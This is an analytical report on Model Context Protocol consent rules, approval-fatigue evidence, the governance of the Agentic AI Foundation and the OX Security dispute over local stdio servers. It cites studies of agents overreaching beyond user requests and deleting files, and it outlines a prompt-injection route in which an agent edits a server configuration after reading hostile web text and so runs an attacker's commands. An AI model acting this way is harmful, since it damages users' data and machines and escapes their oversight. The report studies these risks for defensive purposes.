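Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), servers MUST NOT use forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, and MUST use URL mode for them. Clients have duties too:

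- They MUST make clear which server is asking.
- They MUST offer clear ways to decline and to cancel.
- They MUST let users review and change a form before sending it.
- They MUST show the domain of a web address and get the user's consent before opening it.

The protocol also defines a message in which the client reports whether the user accepted, declined or just closed the dialog, and the server MUST handle a refusal. An ordinary tool call has no field for the user's decision. If the user refuses one, the client doesn't send it.

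### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The rules on tool approval have barely changed since MCP's release. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) already contained the consent principles, written with a lower-case "must", and the sentence about enforcement. The first tools page already used SHOULD for human approval. Nearly all the changes concerned features the maintainers added later.

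| Rule | November 2024 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get consent before invoking any tool | "must", lower case | "must", lower case | "must", lower case |
| Keep a human in the loop who can deny tool calls | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Distrust annotations from untrusted servers | No annotations yet | MUST | MUST |
| Never request passwords or keys by form | No elicitation yet | MUST NOT | MUST NOT |
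| Let users decline a server's question | No elicitation yet | MUST | MUST |
| Drop tools with malformed header names | No such headers yet | No such headers yet | MUST |

MCP added annotations in March 2025 and elicitation in June. The elicitation rules show that the maintainers are willing to strengthen a conduct rule. The first version, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), only recommended (SHOULD) that clients identify the server and offer a way to decline. Five months later, Model Context Protocol (2025) required both (MUST) and added URL mode.

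That November revision also narrowed the June text's ban on servers requesting any "sensitive information", a term the June text didn't define. The November text defines it as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorise transactions, and explicitly doesn't ban requests for names and email addresses outright. Read literally, the definition also excludes a medical diagnosis, which does neither. The newer rule is clearer and protects accounts better, but on its face it protects privacy less.

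Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists many changes in the July 2026 revision of MCP, but none to tool consent. The overview did lose its separate approval rules for sampling, a feature the maintainers deprecated. MCP Apps, an official extension, lets servers supply small interactive interfaces, such as forms and charts, that appear inside a conversation. Model Context Protocol (2026) said in its release candidate announcement that anything a user triggers in these interfaces goes through the same consent path as a direct tool call. The host still determines how demanding that path is.

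### Four ways to tidy a folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of 60 files. The agent finds a "delete_file" tool on a connected server and decides to delete 40 old files, one of which is the only copy of a signed lease. The host's designers could handle the deletions in several ways.

| Design | What the user experiences | Lower-case consent principle | Human-in-the-loop SHOULD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
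| A prompt each time | 40 dialogs, one per file | Met | Met |
| One prompt for the whole plan | A list of 40 files to approve or correct | Met | Met, if the agent keeps to the list |
| "Always allow" | One dialog, then 39 silent deletions | Arguably met | Doubtful after the first call |
| No prompt | A summary once the files are gone | Not met, unless installing the server counts as consent | Not followed, which is acceptable only with good reason |

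None of these designs breaks a capitalised MUST. "Always allow" is the hardest to classify, because consent "before invoking any tool" could mean consent to each call or consent to each tool, and in the second case a single click is enough. The user can still interrupt the agent or withdraw the permission, but 39 deletions might take only a few seconds. The maintainers evidently don't expect a prompt for every call, since in their post on annotations they give skipping the dialog as an example of what a client can do with a trusted read-only label.

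The annotation rule leads to an odd result if an untrusted server falsely labels "delete_file" as read-only. A host that skips the prompt because it relies on the label violates a MUST, but a host that never reads labels and never prompts for anything only departs from a SHOULD, even though its user is less safe.

A per-file prompt that shows only "delete_file" and a path also doesn't indicate whether another copy exists. A prompt for the whole plan at least shows the lease beside 39 files of old drafts, where it might stand out.

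### What applications do

The best evidence on how developers have responded comes from Majeed and colleagues, who studied open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. They ran 46 searches on GitHub and discarded very small or little-noticed projects, which left 6,994 candidates. A language model then identified which of these were real MCP applications, and 1,723 remained after checks. The researchers read the code of 50 applications to develop categories, and a second model applied these to the rest. Its labels agreed with human labels 98.3% of the time on the original 50 and 96.5% on a further random sample of 30.

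They found that 37.2% of the applications had a blocking approval step, meaning that a tool would not run until the user responded. The other 62.8% had none. Softer controls were more common:

- 90.8% kept logs of at least part of the process.
- 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance.
- 20.0% had neither an approval step nor such a switch, so the model could call any tool at will.

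The most common combination, at 40.0%, was logging and an on/off switch with no approval step. In the folder example, the user of such an application would turn on the file server once and learn about the lease from a log.

These figures don't measure compliance exactly. The study looked at source code, so an application counts as having an approval step even if its users can choose "always allow" and never see the dialog again. It covers only open-source projects and doesn't weight them by popularity. About 31% of them were developer tools or infrastructure, for which an approval prompt may make little sense. But even among the roughly 1,184 assistants built for end users, at most 54% could have an approval step, because only 638 applications in the whole study had one.

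Large commercial hosts started out more cautious but have been growing less so. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to request approval for every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. That announcement introduced "auto mode", in which Claude makes the permission decisions and safeguards check actions before they run. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, but remained optional for enterprise customers and for developers who use Claude through its API.

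Many of these prompts concern the agent's built-in tools, which MCP doesn't govern. But where auto mode covers tools from MCP servers, Anthropic, which wrote the human-in-the-loop recommendation, now sells a product that by default doesn't ask a person to approve each call. The recommendation is a SHOULD, which allows exceptions for a good reason, and Anthropic has offered one.

### What users do with prompts

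Anthropic's reason is that people stop reading permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of them. That rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, because most of the requests were probably harmless and deserved approval.

A test with planted dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. According to the website Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results, people stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If users were equally inattentive to deletions, asking about every file would save the lease about one time in six at best. Anthropic gains commercially when its agents run longer without interruption, so an independent replication would be valuable, but the decline over a session is what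 one would expect from approval fatigue.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. The experiment compared approval of each action, automated review, and policies that participants wrote in advance. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), participants' own policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a human explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time.

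Some users turn off approval prompts. New Claude Code users run about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, and that share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative prompts to 31. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive users to choose "always allow", since they can otherwise face hundreds of dialogs in a session.

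*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of production agents by Wang and colleagues, finds that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which technical users can usually judge but others typically cannot.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those plan rejections must be requests for a better plan, unrelated to safety. Still, they suggest that users read plans, which favours the single list of 40 files over 40 dialogs.

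Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they handle permission requests. Participants weighed an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and how familiar they were with the agent, and they checked less closely when they were short of time. The researchers recommend that tools make clear whether an action can be undone, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, as an "always allow" button does.

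### Can a rule nobody enforces set a norm?

MCP's approval rule is arguably just advice, because its maintainers admit they can't enforce it. They attach no penalty or reward to the rule, so by Buchanan and Keohane's definition they are hardly ruling. Their conformance tests can't detect violations either, because a "tools/call" message looks the same whether a person considered and approved it, approved it without reading it, or never saw it.

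This is partly a design choice. *Anumati* (2026) proposes that a server publish a usage policy and the calling agent record that it accepts, and notes that MCP has no formal way to record this kind of consent. MCP could add a similar record of a user's approval. But a careless host could fill it in without asking the user, so the specification is mostly correct that the protocol itself cannot enforce consent.

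The admission doesn't explain why tool approval is only a SHOULD. The maintainers could have required human approval without being able to police it, as they did when they made it a MUST for clients to display a "decline" button for a server's question. Ease of testing does seem to matter somewhat to contributors, though. A draft of the proposal for URL mode used a MUST NOT to ban web addresses from every other field, and one reviewer worried that a test to enforce this would be too restrictive. The published rule is a SHOULD NOT that covers only clickable addresses in forms.

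The maintainers probably had a better reason for not making human approval a MUST, since that would have put every unattended agent in violation of the specification. They say developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach, while enterprise customers want richer warnings.

Defenders of the rules can reply that a norm can work without enforcement by setting expectations, influencing the defaults developers choose, and settling who is to blame when something goes wrong. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

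Some evidence suggests that the rules shape expectations. At least one academic paper treats consent as mandatory under MCP, and other protocol designers have copied parts of the text. Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard, bases its rules for questioning users on MCP's July 2026 version and repeats the client's duties as MUSTs. However, it copied the elicitation text, which is strongly worded.

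MCP's recommendation of human approval seems to have had little effect on defaults. More than a year and a half later, most open-source applications had no approval step. Even fewer might have had one without the recommendation, but no study has tested that. In at least one case, practice came before the rule. A proposal to require a consent dialog before one-click installation of a local server cites dialogs that the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had.

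Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of applications use an official SDK, so an approval step that was on by default in the SDKs could have reached most of them. NextChat, their example of an application with no approval step, is built on the official SDK, which evidently doesn't require one.

Blame is the most plausible of the three effects and the least documented. The overview makes the host responsible for obtaining consent. If the lease disappears without a prompt, the server's developer can cite that rule, and so can a customer who complains to the host's maker. If the host does show a prompt, the blame moves from its maker to the user who clicked "allow". This is convenient for the maker, but hardly fair if it knows that its users approve 97% of requests and miss most of the dangerous ones.

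On balance, MCP's approval rule has not produced the behaviour it recommends, but it does give critics a standard to cite and assign responsibility, though hosts can still decide how much oversight their users get. Stronger wording alone would not fix this, because users faced with a mandatory prompt for every call would mostly just click through more prompts. The evidence favours rules about what a person needs to see, such as the full list of files and whether a deletion can be undone.

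## The transfer of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation

The people who control MCP's specification decide whether human approval remains only a recommendation. Until December 2025 the project belonged to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how often agents stop to ask for approval. On 9 December Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The project's announcement, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), presented the move as a way to ensure vendor neutrality. ITPro reported the company's pledge at the time in an article titled *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'*.

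The donation changed who legally holds MCP and who funds it, but technical authority stayed with the maintainers, under a hierarchy that one of them had proposed five months earlier. Judging how neutral MCP has become therefore requires looking at both AAIF, which organisations join, usually by paying, and the separate group of maintainers, who are appointed as individuals.

### What changed hands

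The Linux Foundation usually separates a project's money from the project. The money goes into a directed fund, a budget controlled by a board of members. The project becomes a "series" of LF Projects, LLC, a Delaware company that keeps each project in its own compartment. *The Yocto Project Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, a Linux Foundation contract for an unrelated project, states that the fund's purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds" for the technical project. Under the charter of OpenInfra, another directed fund, the board manages the fund and each technical project has its own charter.

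Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* describes AAIF as a directed fund, while MCP's governance page identifies MCP as a series of LF Projects. That page gives AAIF's board no role in technical decisions. Under MCP's rules, the maintainers could ignore even a unanimous board vote for a stricter rule on human approval.

| Matter | Position after the transfer |
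| --- | --- |
| Use of the name and trademarks | LF Projects' policies apply |
| Code and specification | Apache License 2.0, unless the core maintainers approve another open licence |
| Documentation | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 |
| Copyright in new contributions | Stays with the copyright holder |
| Technical decisions | MCP's maintainers |
| Changes to MCP's governance rules | MCP's maintainers, with the approval of LF Projects |

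The Apache 2.0 licence is probably the most valuable protection for outsiders. It lets anyone copy, modify and sell what it covers, so a company that falls out with the maintainers can keep using the text it already has. However, a company that forks MCP may not be free to call the result MCP. The trademark is under LF Projects' policies, so Anthropic should no longer be able to decide alone who may advertise support for the protocol.

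Contributors do not have to sign copyright over to the project, so Anthropic presumably still owns what its employees write, as does every other company whose staff contribute. This matters fairly little because the licence is open. Anthropic also kept its directory of connectors for Claude, which was never part of the specification.

### What a membership buys

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sells memberships in tiers. The table combines the dues on its membership page with the seats that Bucknall and colleagues found in its charters. The dues shown are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and others pay up to $20,000 more.

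| Tier | Dues | Governing board | Technical committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platinum (at most eight) | $350,000 | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected seat for the whole tier | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None | None |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None | None |

The platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have filled the tier since AAIF launched, and under the charter "at no time may there be more than eight". The membership page lists the platinum price of $350,000 but marks the tier as not available. A ninth company could join only if one of the eight left or the foundation raised the cap.

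The governing board controls the budget, oversees outreach and reviews proposals to add projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed eight people in July 2026. David Nalley of AWS was the chair, and April Kyle Nassi of Google was the treasurer. Linzy McCartney, an intellectual property lawyer, represented Anthropic, and Zhong Wu of Shopify held the gold seat. The page listed nobody from Block, so one platinum seat may have been vacant.

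The technical committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews each proposal. It consists of one representative from each platinum company, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's list of committee members. Companies in lower tiers can take part through working groups on subjects such as security, identity and commerce. The foundation's *Working Groups* page lists people from Cisco, Diagrid and Shopify among the chairs, so a company outside the top tier can lead one. But the working groups can only make proposals, which go to the board and the technical committee.

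### Three percent of members, eight of nine seats

Membership has doubled since February 2026, while the charter's allocation of seats has stayed the same. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) counted 146 members that month. The later figures in the table come from the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) and *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), and from an October release by the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

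| Month in 2026 | Members | New gold members announced | Platinum companies as a share of members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 146 | 18 | 5.5% |
| May | 190 | 4 | 4.2% |
| August | 247 | 3 | 3.2% |
| October | 305 | 7 | 2.6% |

In August, the platinum companies made up about 3% of the membership and held eight of the nine board seats the charter describes. The only seat for the other 239 members belonged to the gold tier.

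AAIF's platinum members get far more representation for their money than its gold members, mainly because they were there at the start. The four announcements add up to 32 new gold members, and Shopify had joined earlier, so there are at least 33, assuming none has left. At the listed price, those 33 pay a total of $6.6 million and share one seat, while the eight platinum companies pay $2.8 million and have eight seats. The dues therefore don't quite support the conclusion that AAIF sells influence to whoever pays most.

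Many public-interest organisations are associate members, which is the free tier. Recent ones include the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, as well as Mozilla, Stanford University and the US standards agency NIST. Associate members can join community work and propose working groups, but they have no vote and no seat on the board.

The Gates Foundation may be an exception. It joined in September 2026 as AAIF's first philanthropic member, with the stated aim of representing the needs of low-income countries. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* says that Matt Vasey, the Gates Foundation's senior advisor on AI strategy, is taking a seat on the board, but does not specify which seat. The October release lists the Gates Foundation as a gold member, and the charter gives that tier only one seat, which Wu had held since January.

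Vasey may have replaced Wu, or the board may have added a seat. Bucknall and colleagues, who checked AAIF's pages in early October, still counted only one leader from outside the eight companies, which suggests a replacement. But gold members are supposed to elect their representative, and it would be odd for them to elect someone whose organisation had only just joined. The platinum companies keep their majority either way, with eight of nine seats if Vasey replaced Wu and eight of ten if the seat is new.

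A replacement would also put Vasey in an awkward position. Vasey came to speak for underserved communities but would be the only board representative of companies such as JPMorgan Chase, Visa, Huawei and Alibaba, which may want quite different things.

### The startup veto

AAIF's charter has a special rule for the foundation's first three years. During this "startup period", platinum members that have contributed projects can veto four kinds of decision:

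- amendments to the charter
- new rules or policies
- an increase in the platinum cap
- the admission of further projects

Bucknall and colleagues write that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the three founding projects, hold this veto. If the period began at the launch, it ends in December 2028.

The veto protects the existing allocation of seats. Even if the gold members persuaded most of the board that they deserved three seats, the change would require a charter amendment, which any one of the three companies could block. The same would apply if a company such as Shopify wanted to become a ninth platinum member.

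Founders often want this kind of protection because a company that donates a valuable project has reason to fear that competitors will join the new foundation, outvote it and develop the project in ways it never intended. Without the veto, Anthropic might have kept MCP. But this reasoning applies best to decisions about the donated projects, and MCP's own hierarchy already shields MCP from the board. It is harder to see why Block, which contributed the agent framework goose, needs the power to keep out someone else's project.

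So far the veto has not stopped AAIF from adding projects. It admitted agentgateway in June, A2A in August and Agent Router in September. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reported that it added four more in October, including one from OpenAI, for a total of ten. These admissions are weak evidence about how the founders would treat a direct competitor to MCP, since A2A does a different job from MCP.

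It is also unclear whether the group of veto holders can grow. Google, a platinum member, created A2A but gave it to the Linux Foundation before AAIF existed. On a generous reading of the rule, Google has now contributed a project too, though Bucknall and colleagues don't count Google among the veto holders.

### Two lead maintainers for life

The people who decide the text of the protocol belong to a second hierarchy, inside MCP. It goes back to a proposal of July 2025 by David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer who leads the project. Soria Parra (2025), in *Model Context Protocol Governance*, explained that the hierarchy was "effectively how the project decisions are made today", and argued for writing it down because informal decisions lacked transparency and accountability. The main ranks are now as follows:

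1. Contributors report problems, join discussions or submit work. Anyone can be one.
2. Members have contributed for two or three months and found sponsors. Only they may submit edits directly to the specification's repository.
3. Maintainers run a particular area, such as an SDK or a working group.
4. Core maintainers vote on changes to the specification. They appoint and remove maintainers, and can overrule them by majority vote.
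5. Lead maintainers can veto any decision by maintainers or core maintainers. They also appoint and remove core maintainers.

The current lead maintainers are Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Delimarsky holds the post that the original proposal gave to Justin Spahr-Summers, who has since stepped back. The other six core maintainers are Peter Alexander, Paul Carleton, Nick Cooper, Clare Liguori, Caitie McCaffrey and Kurtis Van Gent. All eight work for AAIF's platinum companies, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

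The Model Context Protocol project's contributor ladder, the page that defines its roles, describes lead maintainer as a founding role "held for life", with no way to advance into it. When one lead maintainer leaves, the other picks the successor. The core maintainers choose a successor only if no lead maintainer remains.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that the community has no way to remove an unpopular leader. That is right in practice, although two rules could be used to remove a lead maintainer in limited cases. The core maintainers may start the succession process if they determine that a lead maintainer can't continue to serve and can't give notice personally. A general clause also allows the project to revoke a role for breaches of the code of conduct or long inactivity, but it doesn't specify who would apply it to a lead maintainer. Neither rule covers a lead maintainer who is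 active and follows the code of conduct but makes decisions that most of the community dislikes.

### How the rules could change

Suppose contributors want to fix this by letting two-thirds of the core maintainers remove a lead maintainer. Under MCP's governance page, the amendment would have to go through the following steps:

1. A lead maintainer proposes it. Nobody else may.
2. The proposal sets out its reasons and the exact new wording.
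3. A comment period of at least five days follows.
4. The core maintainers hold a recorded vote, and two-thirds of them must approve.
5. LF Projects approves the change.

The first step is the obstacle, because one of the two lead maintainers would have to propose the amendment that makes them both removable. The threshold in the fourth step is easier for the lead maintainers to meet than it looks, because they belong to the core maintainer group. If both can vote, an amendment needs six of eight votes, so one that they both support needs four of the other six.

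Lead maintainers can also change who votes by directly appointing or removing core maintainers, and the governance page contains no rule against doing so before a vote on an amendment. Nothing suggests that they have done this, but the power makes core maintainers a weaker check than the two-thirds rule implies. It also leaves LF Projects as the only participant in the process whose position doesn't depend on the lead maintainers.

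MCP's two lead maintainers can start or block any decision to increase accountability, but they need others to complete it. Bucknall and colleagues write that only these two people can make such a decision, which is slightly too strong. The difference is small for a contributor who wants reform, but it would matter a good deal if the lead maintainers tried to give themselves more power, because LF Projects could refuse.

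### Three people with posts in both layers

On paper, AAIF and MCP have separate leaderships. Three people belong to both:

- The chair of AAIF's technical committee works for Anthropic and is one of MCP's two lead maintainers.
- The committee's co-chair works for Microsoft and is an MCP core maintainer.
- Nick Cooper, OpenAI's technical lead for protocols, is an MCP core maintainer and sits on both the technical committee and the governing board.

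Some overlap is sensible, because a committee that reviews agent protocols needs people who understand them, and the maintainers of the foundation's best-known project are obvious candidates. But this committee also reviews proposals to admit new projects. If developers offered AAIF a rival to MCP, for example one with stricter rules on consent, the committee's chair and co-chair would both be leaders of MCP.

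A conflict-of-interest policy could address this by requiring people to step aside. Bucknall and colleagues found no such policy in AAIF's charter. MCP has a similar rule at a lower level. When a dispute inside a working group goes to a core maintainer, that person must not share an employer with any of the parties. The people who wrote MCP's rules evidently know about the problem, but this rule covers only disputes within working groups.

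The staff also have ties to member companies, as expected in a small field. AAIF's chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, who helps shape which projects join, used to be head of open source at Block, according to the foundation's staff page. Its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, previously worked at Google and AT&T.

### How other Linux Foundation projects do it

Bucknall and colleagues tested whether all of this is ordinary for an industry foundation by comparing AAIF with two other Linux Foundation funds. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a popular library for building AI models. Like AAIF, both sell memberships in tiers and give each platinum member a board seat, but they are more generous than AAIF to everyone else.

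| Group | AAIF board | CNCF board | PyTorch board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold members | 1 seat in total | 1 per 5 members, up to 3 | 1 per 3 members |
| Silver members | None | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 |
| Others | None | 4 seats, including 2 for elected project committers | 2 seats, including 1 for an associate member |

AAIF's platinum members would lose their board majority under either CNCF's or PyTorch's rules. AAIF has eight platinum members, at least 33 gold members and, by the same count of announcements, at least 172 silver members. Under CNCF's rules, its board would have 18 seats, and platinum members would hold 8 of them (44%). Under PyTorch's rules, the board would have at least 24 seats, and the platinum share would be at most 33%.

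The calculation somewhat favors the other two funds. Neither has a platinum cap, so large companies can keep joining the top tier and gaining seats, and big vendors may dominate the real boards just as much as at AAIF. AAIF's cap limits the number of such seats, but it also reserves them for the same eight companies for as long as they stay. Limiting the size of a board is not unusual. The charter of FINOS (2024), a Linux Foundation fund for financial software, sets an initial maximum of 22 board representatives. AAIF's limit stands out because it applies to the top tier and the founders had already reached it on the first day.

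The technical bodies differ even more. CNCF's Technical Oversight Committee has eleven members. The governing board elects six, companies that use the software elect two, project maintainers elect one, and the existing committee elects the last two. PyTorch's technical council has one seat for each project and one for every three gold members. Platinum companies hold every seat on AAIF's committee.

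CNCF also has an advisory body for "end user" organisations, a category that excludes companies selling software that its projects produce. An equivalent for agent protocols would give a formal voice to hospitals, banks or city governments that run agents but don't sell them. These organisations may care about approval prompts for different reasons than vendors do, because they have to explain to patients or customers what the agent did, but they would not represent those patients or customers.

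MCP differs most from other individual projects in how it chooses its leaders. Active contributors to Kubernetes elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch is a fairer comparison because, like MCP, it has a lead maintainer with final authority, known among open-source developers as a "benevolent dictator for life". But a supermajority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer. MCP has no such removal clause, although Soria Parra's proposal named PyTorch as one of its models.

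### The case for the current arrangement

AAIF describes itself as the "neutral home" of agent technology, but its charter has no section on values that would commit it to neutrality. The values section of CNCF's charter lists neutrality and commits CNCF to avoiding "pay-to-play" decisions. Nalley presented the arrival of the gold members' representative as a sign of "inclusive, community-driven governance". Bucknall and colleagues contrast this claim with the wider representation at the other two funds. They also cite Widder and colleagues, who argue that some AI companies use the language of openness to entrench their dominance.

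Bucknall and colleagues worry that the rules allow lead maintainers to favour their employer's products, block features that help competitors, or decline a security measure their employer dislikes. They do not accuse anyone at MCP or AAIF of abusing power.

Defenders of the arrangement can point to the rule that seats in MCP belong to individuals. No company has a reserved seat, and maintainers who change jobs keep theirs. According to Soria Parra's proposal, the rule is meant to put the protocol's integrity ahead of corporate interests, prevent capture by a single organisation, and preserve continuity. Under the contributor ladder, maintainers are also expected to put the project's interests ahead of any employer's.

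The rule gives a maintainer some independence, since an employer can't send a more obedient replacement. But the employer still pays the maintainer's salary and sets their other duties. Because the rule ignores employers, it also doesn't limit how many maintainers one company may have. At least two of the eight people at the top, Soria Parra and Carleton, come from Anthropic. Giving each company exactly one seat would make the project look more corporate, but might better protect it from capture by any one of them.

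Much of the work on MCP and at AAIF is also public. MCP's core maintainers meet every two weeks, and their notes on proposals should be public. Every nomination gets a seven-day comment period. Nalley reports that AAIF's technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone attend as an observer. A journalist or researcher could learn a great deal about MCP without paying.

They would have much less power to act on what they learned. Observers on the technical committee have no vote, and neither do gold, silver or associate members. Nalley makes no similar offer about governing board meetings, and MCP's rules allow private channels for some communications. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developing MCP in public makes it more transparent, but find that its leaders' limited accountability counteracts this benefit. Publicity is probably a fairly good check on embarrassing decisions but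 a poor one on dull decisions, such as leaving a SHOULD unchanged.

Rivalry among the companies is a stronger safeguard. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI compete for many of the same customers, and all four have seats on AAIF's board and technical committee. At least three of them also employ core maintainers of MCP. If Anthropic tried to change MCP to benefit Claude, competitors' employees who know the protocol well would notice quickly.

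Nalley's main example of this cooperation is MCP Apps, an extension for interactive interfaces that OpenAI and Anthropic developed together and launched in January 2026. Nalley says the move to neutral governance made it possible. That seems too strong, because MCP Apps launched only seven weeks after AAIF did, and OpenAI had already supported MCP for most of a year. Still, the project shows that two fierce competitors can agree on a shared design, and a neutral owner can only have made that easier.

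Although these four companies compete, they all sell AI agents and would probably prefer a protocol that doesn't force agents to stop for approval more often than customers want. None of them has much reason to represent third parties, such as a colleague whose sick note an agent sends to a supplier. Shared control therefore makes AAIF reasonably neutral among its largest members, but much less neutral between them and everyone else.

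The remaining defence is that a small group keeps a fast-moving design coherent. MCP's contributor ladder makes this explicit policy, with a small core group that delegates work to maintainers and working groups. The argument has some merit, because a protocol that dozens of companies amend by negotiation can easily fill up with options that nobody implements the same way. One could also argue that strong leadership suits a young project and that its leaders will share power once development slows.

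Bucknall and colleagues reply that only AAIF's startup period has an end date. MCP's rules contain no commitment to loosen control later, and so many companies have built on MCP that contributors who lose patience can't realistically take their work to a rival. PyTorch's example also weakens the argument that coherence requires permanent lead maintainers. Under a removal clause, a lead maintainer who has the confidence of most core maintainers would keep the position and could still veto incoherent proposals. MCP could adopt the same clause without adding anyone to its leadership, but Soria Parra or Delimarsky would have to propose it.

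## The dispute over who must secure local MCP servers

About a month after MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, OX Security reported what it considered a flaw at the protocol's core. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected". The two companies agreed on most of the technical facts but disagreed about whether the people who write MCP's official code must prevent a dangerous mistake, or whether each developer who uses that code must avoid it.

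### How a local server starts

An MCP server can run on a remote machine or on the user's computer. To start a local server, the host reads a configuration that names a program, and the official SDK has the operating system run that program. The host and server then exchange messages through the program's standard input and output, a channel called stdio.

The SDK runs whatever program the configuration names, without checking that it is an MCP server or that the user meant to run it. This is harmless when users write the configuration themselves, since they could start any program on their own computer anyway. It is dangerous when somebody else can influence the configuration. An online product might let visitors fill it in, or an AI agent might edit it after reading hostile text on a web page. The visitor, or whoever wrote the text, could then run commands on the machine.

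The security firm Cantina notes that MCP's maintainers, in their own guidance, treat local setup as a risk of arbitrary code execution and ask for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing.

### From the report to publication

OX contacted Anthropic in January 2026. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes two suggestions for the SDK, which could have developers list the permitted commands in advance or make them set a flag acknowledging that a product accepts arbitrary commands and must check its input. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* lists two further proposals. Under "manifest-only execution", a client would start only servers that come with a verified description. Marketplaces would also be required to list only servers with manifests signed by an identified developer.

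OX also approached LangChain, whose adapter for MCP builds on the official code. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports that Anthropic and LangChain both called the behaviour expected, and that Anthropic has since released an updated security policy that covers stdio. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as an update to MCP's policy, which is separate from Anthropic's now that MCP belongs to the foundation.

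OX published its findings in mid-April. It says it had told Anthropic of the plan and that Anthropic raised no objection.

### What Anthropic said

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's position comes through OX.

| Position attributed to Anthropic | Source of the wording |
| --- | --- |
| The behaviour is "expected" | OX quotes the word |
| "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability" | ITPro quotes a statement to OX |
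| Stdio is a secure default, and developers must sanitise input | OX's paraphrase |
| MCP assumes a trusted configuration, so the host's developer must add safeguards | Paraphrase by Bucknall and colleagues |

VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that "expected" is the only word Anthropic explicitly put on the record. It also reports that the company issued no public statement of its own and did not respond to a request for comment. ITPro's quotation suggests that Anthropic said slightly more, although that statement too was addressed to OX.

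The longer statement's reason is that the user can approve or deny "the file change". That applies to a coding tool that asks before it edits its own configuration, but not to an online product where a stranger types a command into a settings page, so it answers only part of OX's report. Even for coding tools, the reason depends on people reading prompts, and in Anthropic's own test they missed most of the dangerous ones. OX also reports that in Windsurf, another company's code editor, the change took effect without any action by the user.

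### OX's figures

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives the numbers that most news reports repeated. By OX's count, the affected code has over 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 servers are publicly accessible, and at most 200,000 instances are vulnerable. The download figure shows how widely developers use the code, but a product is exposed only if untrusted input can reach its configuration.

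The individual flaws are firmer evidence. OX says it ran commands on six live platforms and made over 30 disclosures to the projects concerned. It lists ten products with entries in the CVE system, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, though two share a catalogue number, possibly by mistake. OX rates nine of the ten critical and marks three as patched. These entries show that many developers made the same mistake, but not who should have prevented it.

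OX sells security products, and its announcement advertises new features that detect this problem, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers and describing the flaw dramatically. But even its sharpest critic, Ben Hirschberg, accepts the findings. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026), he calls the research real but the naming of Anthropic "a marketing choice". Hirschberg co-founded ARMO, which also sells security products.

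### The case for a fix at the source

OX had to report the same mistake to one project after another, and some were slow to respond. It told the maintainers of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, on 11 January, and they first acknowledged the report directly on 18 March. A change in the official SDKs would protect every product that updates. That could cover many products, since most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied use an official SDK.

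Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, argues that MCP can be made safer without losing functionality. In TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Bustan proposes that the protocol block arbitrary commands by default and let developers enable them with a clearly named flag.

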